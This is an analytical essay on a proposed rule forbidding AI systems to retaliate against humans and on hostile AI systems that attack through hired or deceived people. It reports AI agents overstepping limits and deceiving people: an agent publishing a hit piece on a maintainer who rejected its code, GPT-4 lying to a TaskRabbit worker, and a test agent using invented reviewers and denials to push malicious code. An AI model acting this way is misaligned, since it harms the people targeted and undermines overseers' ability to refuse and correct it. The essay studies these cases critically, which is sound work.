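# Hostile AI systems that attack through people, and the rule against retaliating on humans

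## The rule against retaliating on humans, and the problem it raises

The non-retaliation rule is a proposed limit on how AI systems that act on their own should respond when attacked. An AI system that followed it would never punish a human, but could still punish another AI system. The obvious weakness is that a hostile AI system can get people to carry out its attacks.

Suppose one AI system guards a water company's control network and a hostile AI system is trying to stop the pumps. The network isn't connected to the internet, so the hostile system finds a maintenance technician through a freelance site and pays the technician $2,000 to plug a small device into a socket in the pump room. The technician does so. The guarding system detects the device, cuts it off, and works out within the hour whose pass opened the door. The rule allows it to lock that pass and tell the company what happened,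 but not to empty the technician's bank account, publish the technician's private messages, or threaten to harm the next person who tries this. The hostile system has lost $2,000 and can hire someone else tomorrow.

The case is invented but plausible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that an AI agent it was testing in July 2026 created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

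Here, "defender" means the guarding system and "sender" means the hostile one. The technician is a human proxy, a person who carries out a sender's attack, knowingly or not.

### What the rule forbids and what it leaves open

The rule is that an AI system may retaliate against another AI system but never against a human. Retaliation here means harming a party because of what it did, whether to punish, to deter or to make a threat credible. Harm done to stop an attack under way is defence, which the rule does not cover. A developer would need separate, and probably stricter, limits on how far an AI system may hurt a person in defence.

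The ban covers every kind of penalty, including physical, financial and reputational ones, as well as threats of penalties. The defender could carry out such a threat only by breaking the rule, so anyone who had read the rule would know the threat was a bluff.

Something roughly like the conduct the rule would forbid has already happened. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps run the project, rejected it, partly because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions. The agent researched Shambaugh's background and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet took the agent's side. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied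 having ordered the post or read it beforehand. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Unless it was a human, an AI system harmed a person over a past decision. Shambaugh believes that it also meant to shame him into reversing that decision, which would make the post both a punishment and an attempt to pressure him.

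The defender may still refuse a human's request, block an account or a device, warn the person and anyone else at risk, and report what happened to people with the authority to act on it. Some of these measures can harm the person. A technician whose pass stops working may lose a day's wages, and a report may lead to dismissal or prison. Whether a measure counts as retaliation depends on its purpose. Blocking is defence as long as it keeps the person from doing damage, but if the defender maintains the block after the danger has passed to teach the technician a lesson, it is a punishment. A report leaves the decision about punishment to an employer or a court, which can hear the technician's side. That only works if the report is honest. A defender that exaggerated its report, or used the prospect of one to extract a favour, would be back to making threats.

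### Two ways to deter an attack

The rule matters for security because punishment is one of the two classic ways to deter an attack. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an act by making them believe they will lose more by it than they gain. Punishment deters through the prospect of a later penalty, and denial deters by making the attack unlikely to succeed or too laborious to be worthwhile. Nye adds economic interdependence and norms, but punishment and denial are the core of the classical theory.

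Military strategy distinguishes denial from retaliation. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), a defending force must be able to inflict substantial pain, "not in counter-attack but in defense". A tripwire, by contrast, is a small force placed in harm's way so that an attack on it triggers retaliation. Under this distinction, the non-retaliation rule still allows denial against everyone and rules out punishment only against humans.

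A little arithmetic helps, purely as an illustration. Let G be what the sender gains if the attack succeeds, s the chance of success, C the cost of trying, L the loss that a penalty would inflict on the sender, and q the chance that the penalty comes. A sender that cares only about gains and losses attacks when

sG > C + qL.

Suppose G is 100, s is one half and C is 10. Without any penalty, the attack is worth 40 to the sender. A penalty of 200 would deter it if the chance of the penalty being imposed were above one in five. Denial can also deter the attack, even if nobody punishes it, by reducing the chance of success below one in ten, because the sender would then expect to lose more than it gains.

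All of these quantities are the sender's own estimates. If the sender has never heard of a penalty, or does not believe in it, q is zero, however ready the defender is to impose it. Nye quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that "a threat has to be credible to be efficacious", and describes deterrence as a psychological process that depends on what each side perceives and how clearly the two can communicate. Uncertainty can also work against the attacker, which cannot be sure how well the other side can trace an attack. Nye concludes that imperfect attribution (working out who is responsible for an attack, and with what confidence) still permits some deterrence by punishment. Denial needs no attribution, because the pump-room socket can be disabled for everyone.

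The penalty must also reach the party who decides. L is the sender's loss, so what happens to the technician counts only to the extent that it makes the next technician harder or more expensive to hire.

### Why people get protection and AI systems do not

The first reason for sparing humans is that the defender will sometimes be wrong about who is to blame. The person who appears to be behind an attack may not have known what the task was for, or may not exist. Even governments with large intelligence services make bad first guesses. Nye recalls that many blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. He also notes that a government wants fairly high assurance before it hits back, partly because a malicious third party may be trying to draw it into a fight. The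 same trick would work on an AI system that punished people. An attacker would only have to stage an attack in somebody else's name to make the defender harm people it is supposed to serve.

Mistakes like this are hard to take back. MJ Rathbun's post contained what Shambaugh calls obvious factual hallucinations. The agent published an apology within the same 59-hour stretch of activity, but the original post stayed up.

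Retaliation can also escalate. If an AI system harms a person, that person's family, employer or government may respond in kind. States at war can sometimes agree to spare cities or prisoners because each side has cities and prisoners of its own at risk. An AI system may have neither, so there is less basis for agreeing on mutual limits.

The third reason is oversight, which may be the most important. People can correct an AI system only if they can inspect it, overrule it and switch it off without fear of retaliation. Shambaugh was exercising a small form of oversight when he rejected the code. So was the maintainer in the AISI incident, whose refusal kept the malicious code out, and AISI concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Reviewers who expect a public attack for saying no will say no less often. An AI system allowed to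 punish "attackers" would also have to decide whether an engineer who shuts it down is one of them, and nobody should want to rely on its judgment about that.

None of this applies neatly to AI systems. A hostile AI system has no oversight role that must be protected from fear, and some penalties against it, such as cutting off its access or refusing to deal with it, are easy to reverse after a mistake. But penalties against an AI system can also harm people, since its owners and users may lose money or a service they rely on if it is disabled. The rule forbids harming a human *as a penalty*, so it does not cover this incidental harm to bystanders. A developer would have to decide whether to forbid that too.

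The case for keeping punishment available against AI systems starts with the limits of deterrence by denial. Nye expects good defences to stop most unsophisticated attacks but not the persistent efforts of a major power's military or intelligence agencies. American policy has also moved towards punishment. The Pentagon's 2011 cyber strategy stressed defence over retaliation, in part because the source of an attack is so hard to identify, and the 2015 strategy gave retaliation a larger role. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* goes further, arguing that holding states accountable for malicious acts, and imposing consequences on them, would help to deter such acts.

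Game theory offers a simpler picture in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) sorts the popular strategies into those that ignore the other player's record, such as "always cooperate", and retaliatory ones, which cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect under various conditions. An opponent loses nothing by defecting in every round against a player who always cooperates. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament of such strategies in 1980, and the highest average score went to tit for tat, a retaliatory strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. No strategy does best against every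 field of opponents, though, so the game does not prove that retaliation is always best. The game also has no move for blocking, so a player who doesn't retaliate looks more helpless in it than the defender in the pump-room case would be.

In the Second World War, the threat of retaliation largely deterred chemical attacks on countries that could respond in kind. In Nye's account, it kept Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain or the United States. Japan did use them against Chinese soldiers and civilians.

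### Punishing for effect and punishing out of spite

Allowing an AI system to punish other AI systems doesn't imply that it should want to. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated to frustrate the preferences of others, at least under some conditions. A vengeful agent is spiteful in this sense because it values harming those it thinks have wronged it. An agent that punishes in order to change somebody's behaviour has a different motive, even if the punishment looks the same from outside.

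One test is whether the harm could deter anyone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a hypothetical tournament in which a player can sometimes secretly make an opponent lose 100 points, at no loss to itself. Because the opponent never finds out, the harm can't deter. But if prizes depend on rank, the player should inflict it every time, because lowering a rival's score can improve the player's rank just as raising its own score can. Training that rewards relative standing could therefore make a system spiteful even if nobody intended it.

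Macé and colleagues describe a second route, in which threats deter so well that they are never carried out. Suppose training settles into a state where every agent cooperates because any defection would bring permanent punishment. Since the punishment never happens, training doesn't select against it, even if it is far too harsh. Humans are a poor model here as well. Research they cite finds that people setting a penalty attend more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it prevents the next one, and that players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. This strengthens the case for forbidding retaliation against humans, because a developer might not discover how severe a system's penalties were until the system imposed one.

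Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative agents sometimes, and they look for policies that avoid reinforcing vengefulness while "not making AIs incapable of deterrence". The non-retaliation rule is stricter than this about humans, because it also forbids punishing them in a calm, calculated way. It is looser about other AI systems, and even a thoroughly vengeful system could obey it fully, so work on spite would still be necessary.

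The rule may also be hard to maintain in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats a model's character as a set of correlated tendencies, so training one trait can bring out others. If that is right, a model that has learned to be punitive towards machines may become punitive towards people too, even though the rule distinguishes between them.

The main worry here is exploitation. Macé and colleagues accept that an AI system on humanity's side may get worse deals from misaligned competitors, meaning AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, if others see it as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, and judge that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. They argue that rivals may know little about what shaped a system's preferences, or may have committed to a course of action before those preferences could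 influence them. Their measures would also matter most where alignment has failed, and in that case the system that becomes easier to exploit is itself misaligned.

These reassurances fit the non-retaliation rule less well. A developer who adopted the rule would probably publish it, and a sender that doubted it could test it by hiring one person for a small job and watching what followed. A sender already committed to attacking may not attack more because of the rule, but it could still switch to attacking through the technician instead of directly. In the case that matters, the defender is also not a misaligned system, so people would mind its losses.

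The rule could include a proxy exception that lets the defender retaliate against people who act for a hostile AI system. But that would again expose the technician to every error and overreaction that the rule was meant to prevent. The harder question is whether a defender can keep a hostile system from gaining by attacking through people while still protecting those people.

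## Who counts as a human proxy

A human proxy is a person whose act carries out an attack that an AI system directs. A person is a proxy even if they didn't know that the act served an attack, or couldn't have refused. Whether they knew and whether they could have refused help to distinguish people the system tricked from people it paid, threatened or won over.

The non-retaliation rule protects every human, so the answers don't make any person a permitted target. But they do show whether an AI system is using the person, in which case the defender may punish that system instead. They also matter to anyone drafting a proxy exception, because a clause aimed at paid saboteurs could easily cover a courier who didn't know what was in the parcel.

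| Case | Example | Knew it served an attack? | Could refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting worker | A courier delivers a parcel with a hidden device in it | No | Yes, but saw no reason to |
| Deceived approver | A manager approves a login after a forged request from an engineer | No | Yes, but had false information |
| Front account holder | A student rents out a verified account and asks no questions | Often suspected something | Yes |
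| Paid accomplice | A technician learns what the device does and takes the money | Yes | Yes |
| Coerced person | An operator opens a valve to stop the release of stolen photographs | Usually | Only at a heavy price |
| Convinced follower | A volunteer adopts the AI system's cause and does what it asks | Yes | Yes, though dependence may make it hard |
| Fabricated human | A "contractor" exists only as a profile and a synthetic voice | There is no person | There is no person |

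The pump-room technician could belong in the first row or the fourth, depending on what they thought the device was for. Their actions would look the same on camera in either case.

Someone can know about the attack without knowing that an AI system is behind it, and vice versa. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal study of AI agents that hire people, quotes an advertisement that an agent placed on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents post jobs for humans. The job was to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Anyone who took it would have known that an AI system had posted it, but would have had no reason to suspect a crime. A paid accomplice, on the other hand, might take orders from a "boss" for months without realising that it is a machine.

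A hostile AI system can hide its plan from the people it uses by splitting up the work. In one of Krook's examples, an AI agent preparing a terrorist attack has different people buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space and get tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and somebody who ran only one would not know about the planned attack.

Many people will fall somewhere between knowing and not knowing. Krook notes that wilful ignorance, a "don't ask questions" attitude, may be enough for criminal guilt. The technician might be wilfully ignorant, since $2,000 is a lot of money for plugging in a small device. A defender can rarely tell how much someone suspected.

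The question about refusal distinguishes the blackmailed operator from the paid accomplice, even though both know what they are doing. The freedom to refuse is also a matter of degree. A worker who badly needs the money is freer to refuse than someone facing a threat, but less free than someone who doesn't need the money.

The table includes fabricated humans because they look like proxies from the outside. The rule does not protect them, since there is no real person to protect, but a defender that mistakes a real person for a fabricated one will harm a human. Defenders should therefore treat doubtful cases as human. In the AISI incident, an agent used fake identities of this kind to pressure a software maintainer, who would have become a deceived approver if they had agreed.

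### Shields, independent attackers and users

A nurse who resets a password because a hostile AI system, posing as the IT department, asked for it is a proxy, because the nurse's action helps the attack. Human shields are present but do not act. If the system runs on a hospital's servers, for example, patients may suffer when the defender disables it, although they have done nothing to help the attack. The rule does not cover this incidental harm to bystanders.

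An independent attacker acts without direction from any AI system. A dismissed employee who smashes a pump in anger is an independent attacker, even if the damage suits a hostile AI system.

Some attackers use an AI system as a tool. Krook cites an operation that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers used its Claude model against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. Claude did most of the work autonomously, but the attack still belonged to the hackers. If Claude had hired a courier, the courier would have been helping the hackers carry out their attack.

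### When one party's act counts as another's

Governments have long acted through people they could disown, so international law already has tests for when a state is responsible for such people's conduct. The main one is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as a state's if the person was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. According to the commentary in a United Nations collection of rulings on the articles, any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct at issue.

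Most of the legal argument has been about control. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, an armed group fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them select targets. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ruled in 1986 that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own support, and for the individual acts in which it had taken part and given directions. Judge Ago, who agreed, wrote that members of such a force act for a state only when it has "specifically charged" them with a particular act or task.

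Álvarez Ortega (2015) identifies a second test in the same judgment, the "strict control" or agency test. It covers a group so completely dependent on and controlled by a state that a court can treat the group as one of the state's organs.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set a lower threshold in 1999, in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. According to the ICTY's summary of the judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, "overall control" of an armed group was enough. Financing and equipping the group did not meet this test on their own. The state also had to take part in planning and supervising the group's operations, but it did not have to order each action. The judges wanted to prevent states from acting through private individuals and then dissociating themselves from those individuals when they break the law. However, they distinguished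 organised groups from a single person who performs a specific act for a state, in which case specific instructions still matter.

The International Law Commission doubted that the two courts had disagreed, because the ICTY was deciding which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia and Montenegro, the ICJ applied the effective control test again. It did not attribute the killings at Srebrenica to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide (International Court of Justice, *The Court affirms that it has jurisdiction to deal with the case*, 2007). A company that runs a hostile AI system could be in a similar position if it never ordered an attack but could have stopped one.

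Criminal law puts more weight on what the person knew. An innocent agent is someone who doesn't realise that another person is using them to commit a crime. Krook describes the old English case of Saunders and Archer, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife, who had passed on the poison unknowingly, was not. Krook also draws on *Cogan and Leak* (1976) to argue that a mistaken belief can protect someone. That might cover a worker who wrongly believes that the client has permission to be on the site.

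If an AI system takes the husband's place, the unwitting person is still not guilty under the doctrine, but nobody else can be convicted, because an AI system has no legal personality and, in law, no guilty mind. Krook considers five scenarios, each with four parties: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired person. Only one of the 20 outcomes is clear liability, for a user who orders the crime. Ten others depend on knowledge, intent or negligence. The defender can still identify a sender despite this gap, because the defender is not a criminal court and the rule allows it to penalise an AI system.

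### The tests applied to three attacks

Here are three ways the hostile AI system could attack the water company through people. In the first, the technician follows the AI system's instructions and plugs in the device without knowing what it does. In the second, the AI system funds and equips a protest group and helps plan its campaign, but the members decide on their own to cut the power line to the pumps. In the third, the AI system blackmails an operator into opening a valve. The table treats the AI system as if it were a state or a person that the law could hold responsible.

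| Test | Technician | Protest group | Blackmailed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8 | AI system's act, because it gave the instructions | Depends on what "control" means | AI system's act, because it gave the instructions |
| Effective control (ICJ, 1986 and 2007) | AI system's act | Members' own act | AI system's act |
| Overall control (ICTY, 1999) | AI system's act, through specific instructions | AI system's act | AI system's act, through specific instructions |
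| Innocent agent | Technician is innocent and the AI system is the principal offender | Members are guilty | Operator knew, so needs another defence, such as duress |

The two control tests give different results for the protest group. Under the effective control test, a sender could pay for everything and advise on everything, yet avoid responsibility by letting the group choose the act. The overall control test would prevent this, but the defender might then punish an AI system for a crime that the system neither ordered nor foresaw, which could also harm the system's users.

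The ICJ's treatment of the United States suggests a better answer, which is to hold the AI system responsible for the money, equipment and planning it supplied without also treating the cutting of the power line as the system's act. Similarly, under the United Nations commentary on Article 17, a state that assists a wrongful act is responsible only to the extent of its help, while a state that directs and controls the act is responsible for the act itself. "Proxy" can then mean only a person whose particular act an AI system instructed or controlled.

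The control tests give the same result for the technician and the operator because neither person's knowledge affects whether the AI system was in control, but the innocent agent doctrine distinguishes between them. Article 18 makes a state responsible for a wrongful act that it coerces another state to commit, if the coercing state knows the circumstances. The same reasoning would make the blackmailer responsible for the opened valve.

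People also exceed their orders. Suppose the technician steals a laptop on the way out. Under the commentary to Article 8, a court would ask whether the theft was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and it clearly went beyond it. But if the sender has effective control of the operation, it can't escape responsibility just because the technician disobeyed an instruction. An AI system that directed the break-in step by step would still be responsible if the technician broke a pump while installing the device, even if it had told the technician to be careful.

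The person who acted can still be held responsible, whichever of these control tests is met. The ICTY found that Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb forces and still convicted Tadić.

### A chatbot that encouraged an attack

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that they exchanged more than 5,000 messages. When Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, Sarai replied "That's very wise", according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*.

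On the definition used here, Chail was an independent attacker whom a chatbot encouraged, not a human proxy. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, Hilliard (2023) found that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021 and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot, Sarai, chose neither the target nor the weapon.

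The encouragement may still have influenced Chail. One psychiatrist thought he would have been particularly vulnerable to it because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal, and another thought the supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. The sentencing remarks contain no finding that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime, although Krook reports that Hilliard made one. Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by the day of the attack, but held that his responsibility was still significant because the idea had come before the illness. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in hospital.

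Some of Sarai's messages also worked against the plan. On 11 December Chail wrote that he would probably die, and Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he had remembered this in the castle grounds and given himself up, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. An AI system that was directing an assassination would be very unlikely to send that reply.

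The answer would change if Sarai had proposed the Queen as a target before Chail bought the crossbow. He would then have been a convinced follower, and his illness would have cast doubt on how freely he could refuse.

The case also exposes a weakness in the definition. A hostile AI system could find people who already want to attack its target and encourage them all. It would direct nobody, so none of them would be proxies, but attacks would become more likely. Criminal law treats someone who encourages a crime as an accessory, and even slight encouragement can be enough. Krook cites *Giannetto*, a 1997 English appeal ruling, under which a husband gives enough encouragement if he answers "oh goody" to someone who tells him he intends to kill the husband's wife. Krook thinks a human in Sarai's place would probably have been guilty. A defender could likewise treat deliberate encouragement as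 the AI system's own hostile act, whether or not the human's act also counts as the system's.

### An owner behind an "autonomous" agent

Sometimes a human directs the attack and lets an AI system take the blame. The operator of the MJ Rathbun agent denied ordering its post about Scott Shambaugh, and Shambaugh could only estimate how likely this was to be true. Krook points out that when the user is anonymous and the logs are missing, nobody can tell whether an agent obeyed its user or acted on its own.

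Under international law, a state is not responsible for everything a company does just because it founded or owns the company. But courts can disregard the legal separation between the two when it is only a device for fraud or evasion, and tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to a state that used its ownership to achieve a particular result. By analogy, an owner who set up an agent to carry out the attack has directed it, even if they supervised the agent very little afterwards, but starting an agent for a harmless purpose does not by itself amount to directing whatever it does next.

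An owner who uses an AI agent to attack and then claims it went rogue is an attacker with a tool, and the non-retaliation rule still protects them. A defender that recognizes this can report the owner to the police. If it believes the owner's story, it may punish the agent and consider the matter closed, while the owner opens a new account and starts another agent.

### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people divide responsibility between a human and an AI system. In one of their five online studies, an AI system instructed a human. They recruited 160 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and split them into groups of 78 and 82. Everyone read about Henry Brown, who hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after talking to an AI system. In one version, the system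 tells him to make money by breaking into accounts at that bank. In the other, it tells him only to make money quickly, and the hacking is his idea. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

An earlier study reversed the roles, so that Brown gave the instruction and the AI system did the hacking. Its matching groups had 54 and 56 people.

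| Who instructed whom | Instruction | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI instructed human | Hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI instructed human | Make money | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |
| Human instructed AI | Hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human instructed AI | Make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |

In the top row, the proxy case, the AI system chose both the crime and the victim, but participants still rated the human as much more of a cause. Yet they thought the losses would have been about as likely without the human as without the AI system. They also rated an AI system that gave the instruction to hack the bank as less of a cause (56) than a human who gave it (82). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as more autonomous, and so as freer to depart from an instruction.

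These are opinions about one fictional story, not jury verdicts. Brown also knows that he is robbing a bank and nobody threatens him, so the results are weak evidence of how people would judge a tricked courier or a blackmailed operator. They do suggest that public anger would fall mainly on a knowing proxy, which would suit the sender. Krook sees a similar danger in law enforcement when the user is unknown, because the hired worker may be the only human the police can identify.

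In the bottom two rows, Brown's blame score was 87 when he ordered the hacking and 50 when the AI system chose it. An owner whose agent commits a crime therefore has a strong incentive to say that the crime was the agent's idea, and investigators should check the agent's logs before they believe that claim.

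## What AI systems have done through people so far

AI systems have hired people and lied to them, and at least one has tried to trick a person into approving malicious code. Most of the well-documented cases come from tests, and none shows an AI system using a person because its target would not retaliate against humans.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. TaskRabbit is a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

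ARC Evals, which ran the test, later published the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*. It shows that people supplied much of the plan. Researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the screen in text.

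GPT-4 offered $20, and the worker set up the account. GPT-4 had to solve another CAPTCHA to log in, and it proposed giving the task to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. It reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The worker solved the puzzle, but the answer had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted it, and the researcher ended the test.

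The worker was unwitting, though the "attack" was very mild. They knew they were solving a CAPTCHA for a stranger, but not that the stranger was an AI system, which CAPTCHAs are meant to stop. The episode is good evidence that a 2023 model could deceive someone when this helped it with a task. It provides little evidence about whether a model would choose to go through a person, because the prompt had already specified that approach.

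### A marketplace where agents hire people

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, the site that listed the Barcelona Pepsi job, without a researcher operating the browser for them. An agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay through escrow, which holds the money until the requester approves the work.

Much of what agents ask people to do is harmless. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies were low. A startup told an agent called Luna to set up and staff a shop in San Francisco, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

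Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, looked for harmful jobs on RentAHuman. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 publicly visible task listings, the oldest from 5 February. Of these, 99 were posted directly by software through programmatic channels, not by a person using the website. The site assigns the channel label, so a poster can't simply fake it.

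The listings also have a field for the type of poster, but it was set to "human" in 300 of the 303, including all 99 from programmatic channels. A worker who relied on it could not tell a human employer from an automated one.

Two researchers independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security. They disagreed on 24 and settled those by discussion. They then sorted the abusive listings into six classes. The table's last column gives the type of proxy a worker would most resemble if a hostile AI system had posted the job as part of an attack.

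| Abuse class | Listings | Median pay | Example | Closest proxy type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk | Front account holder |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as somebody else | Paid accomplice |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phone a library to check its opening hours | Unwitting worker |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account | Front account holder |
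| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with a one-time passcode | Unclear |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link | Front account holder |

Mehta and Deshkumar give a median price of $25 per worker across all the listings except two joke listings, but most of the abusive work cost less.

"Abuse" is also too strong a word for some of these listings. The reconnaissance class includes the Pepsi delivery, a request for photographs of a glacier, and seven listings for calls to a public library. It also includes a more worrying job that required finding a named person in San Francisco and approaching them. The classes add up to 35 listings, but the screening test described below counts 51 as abusive, so both totals are rough. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research, from long before AI agents could post jobs, that found abuse in about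 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com.

Nobody knows how many of the 99 programmatic listings came from an AI system acting on its own. Some were clearly automated. One account posted 20 listings under three names, one of them "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds. But a person can write a script that does this, and an AI agent may be posting only what its owner told it to. Mehta and Deshkumar say they directly observed human operators abusing the site but have only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond their owners' wishes. In most cases a human was probably directing the fraud, so the people who took the abusive jobs were not human proxies in the sense used here. The study is relevant mainly because it shows that a sender could recruit people cheaply on the open web without revealing whether it is a human or an AI.

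The data also come from a very young site. More than half of the listings dated from launch week, and the programmatic share fell to 24% afterwards. Requesters had filled at most about 3% of the 12,049 places for workers, though some people may have worked without being hired. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the task and sent proof, but never heard back or got paid.

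#### Would screening help?

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and ran them on the same 303 listings. The rules look for things like shared passwords, requests to move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, and many places at low pay. Together they flagged 52 listings, with only one false positive.

This result probably overstates how well the rules work. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings, and when the rules flagged two borderline cases, the researchers looked again and counted both as abusive. A fair test would use listings they had not seen when they wrote the rules. Mehta and Deshkumar also concede that a careful poster could evade the rules by rephrasing a request or splitting up a large job. The pump-room job from the first section, advertised as routine maintenance for one technician at $2,000, would probably pass all seven rules.

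Screening for crude fraud still seems worthwhile, since it takes few resources and most of the abuse in the sample was crude. It would be much less effective against a carefully planned attack.

#### The site in late 2026

RentAHuman was still running in early December 2026, when its front page advertised more than 787,000 profiles and invited users to let an AI agent choose the worker. The site had reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and 776,000 sign-ups by July, when JURIST published the commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Growth has therefore slowed sharply. The number of profiles also doesn't measure how many people actually work.

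Y Combinator, the startup investor that backs the company, lists a team of three on its *RentAHuman* page and describes projects such as data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat. The site's front page now mentions verified profiles and proof of completed work, which protect whoever is hiring. The site can also exclude people. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary signed up from Iran and was told that paid tasks were not available there.

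### The agent that invented reviewers

The AISI incident of July 2026 is much closer to the problem, because the AI agent sought a real person's help with an attack without being told to. AISI says it had not previously seen such clear autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting.

AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, where an agent has to break in and find, for example, a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

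That agent found a public software project that it appears to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code and wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names. A member of the public then warned that the code contained malware. The agent denied it, then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post that reproduces parts of AISI's technical report, includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that it would look independent.

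The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent had used a fabricated human, the supportive reviewer, to try to turn the maintainer into a deceived approver.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

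### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

During the incident, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as part of the exercise. If it believed this, the case would look more like a dangerous misunderstanding than a willingness to deceive people.

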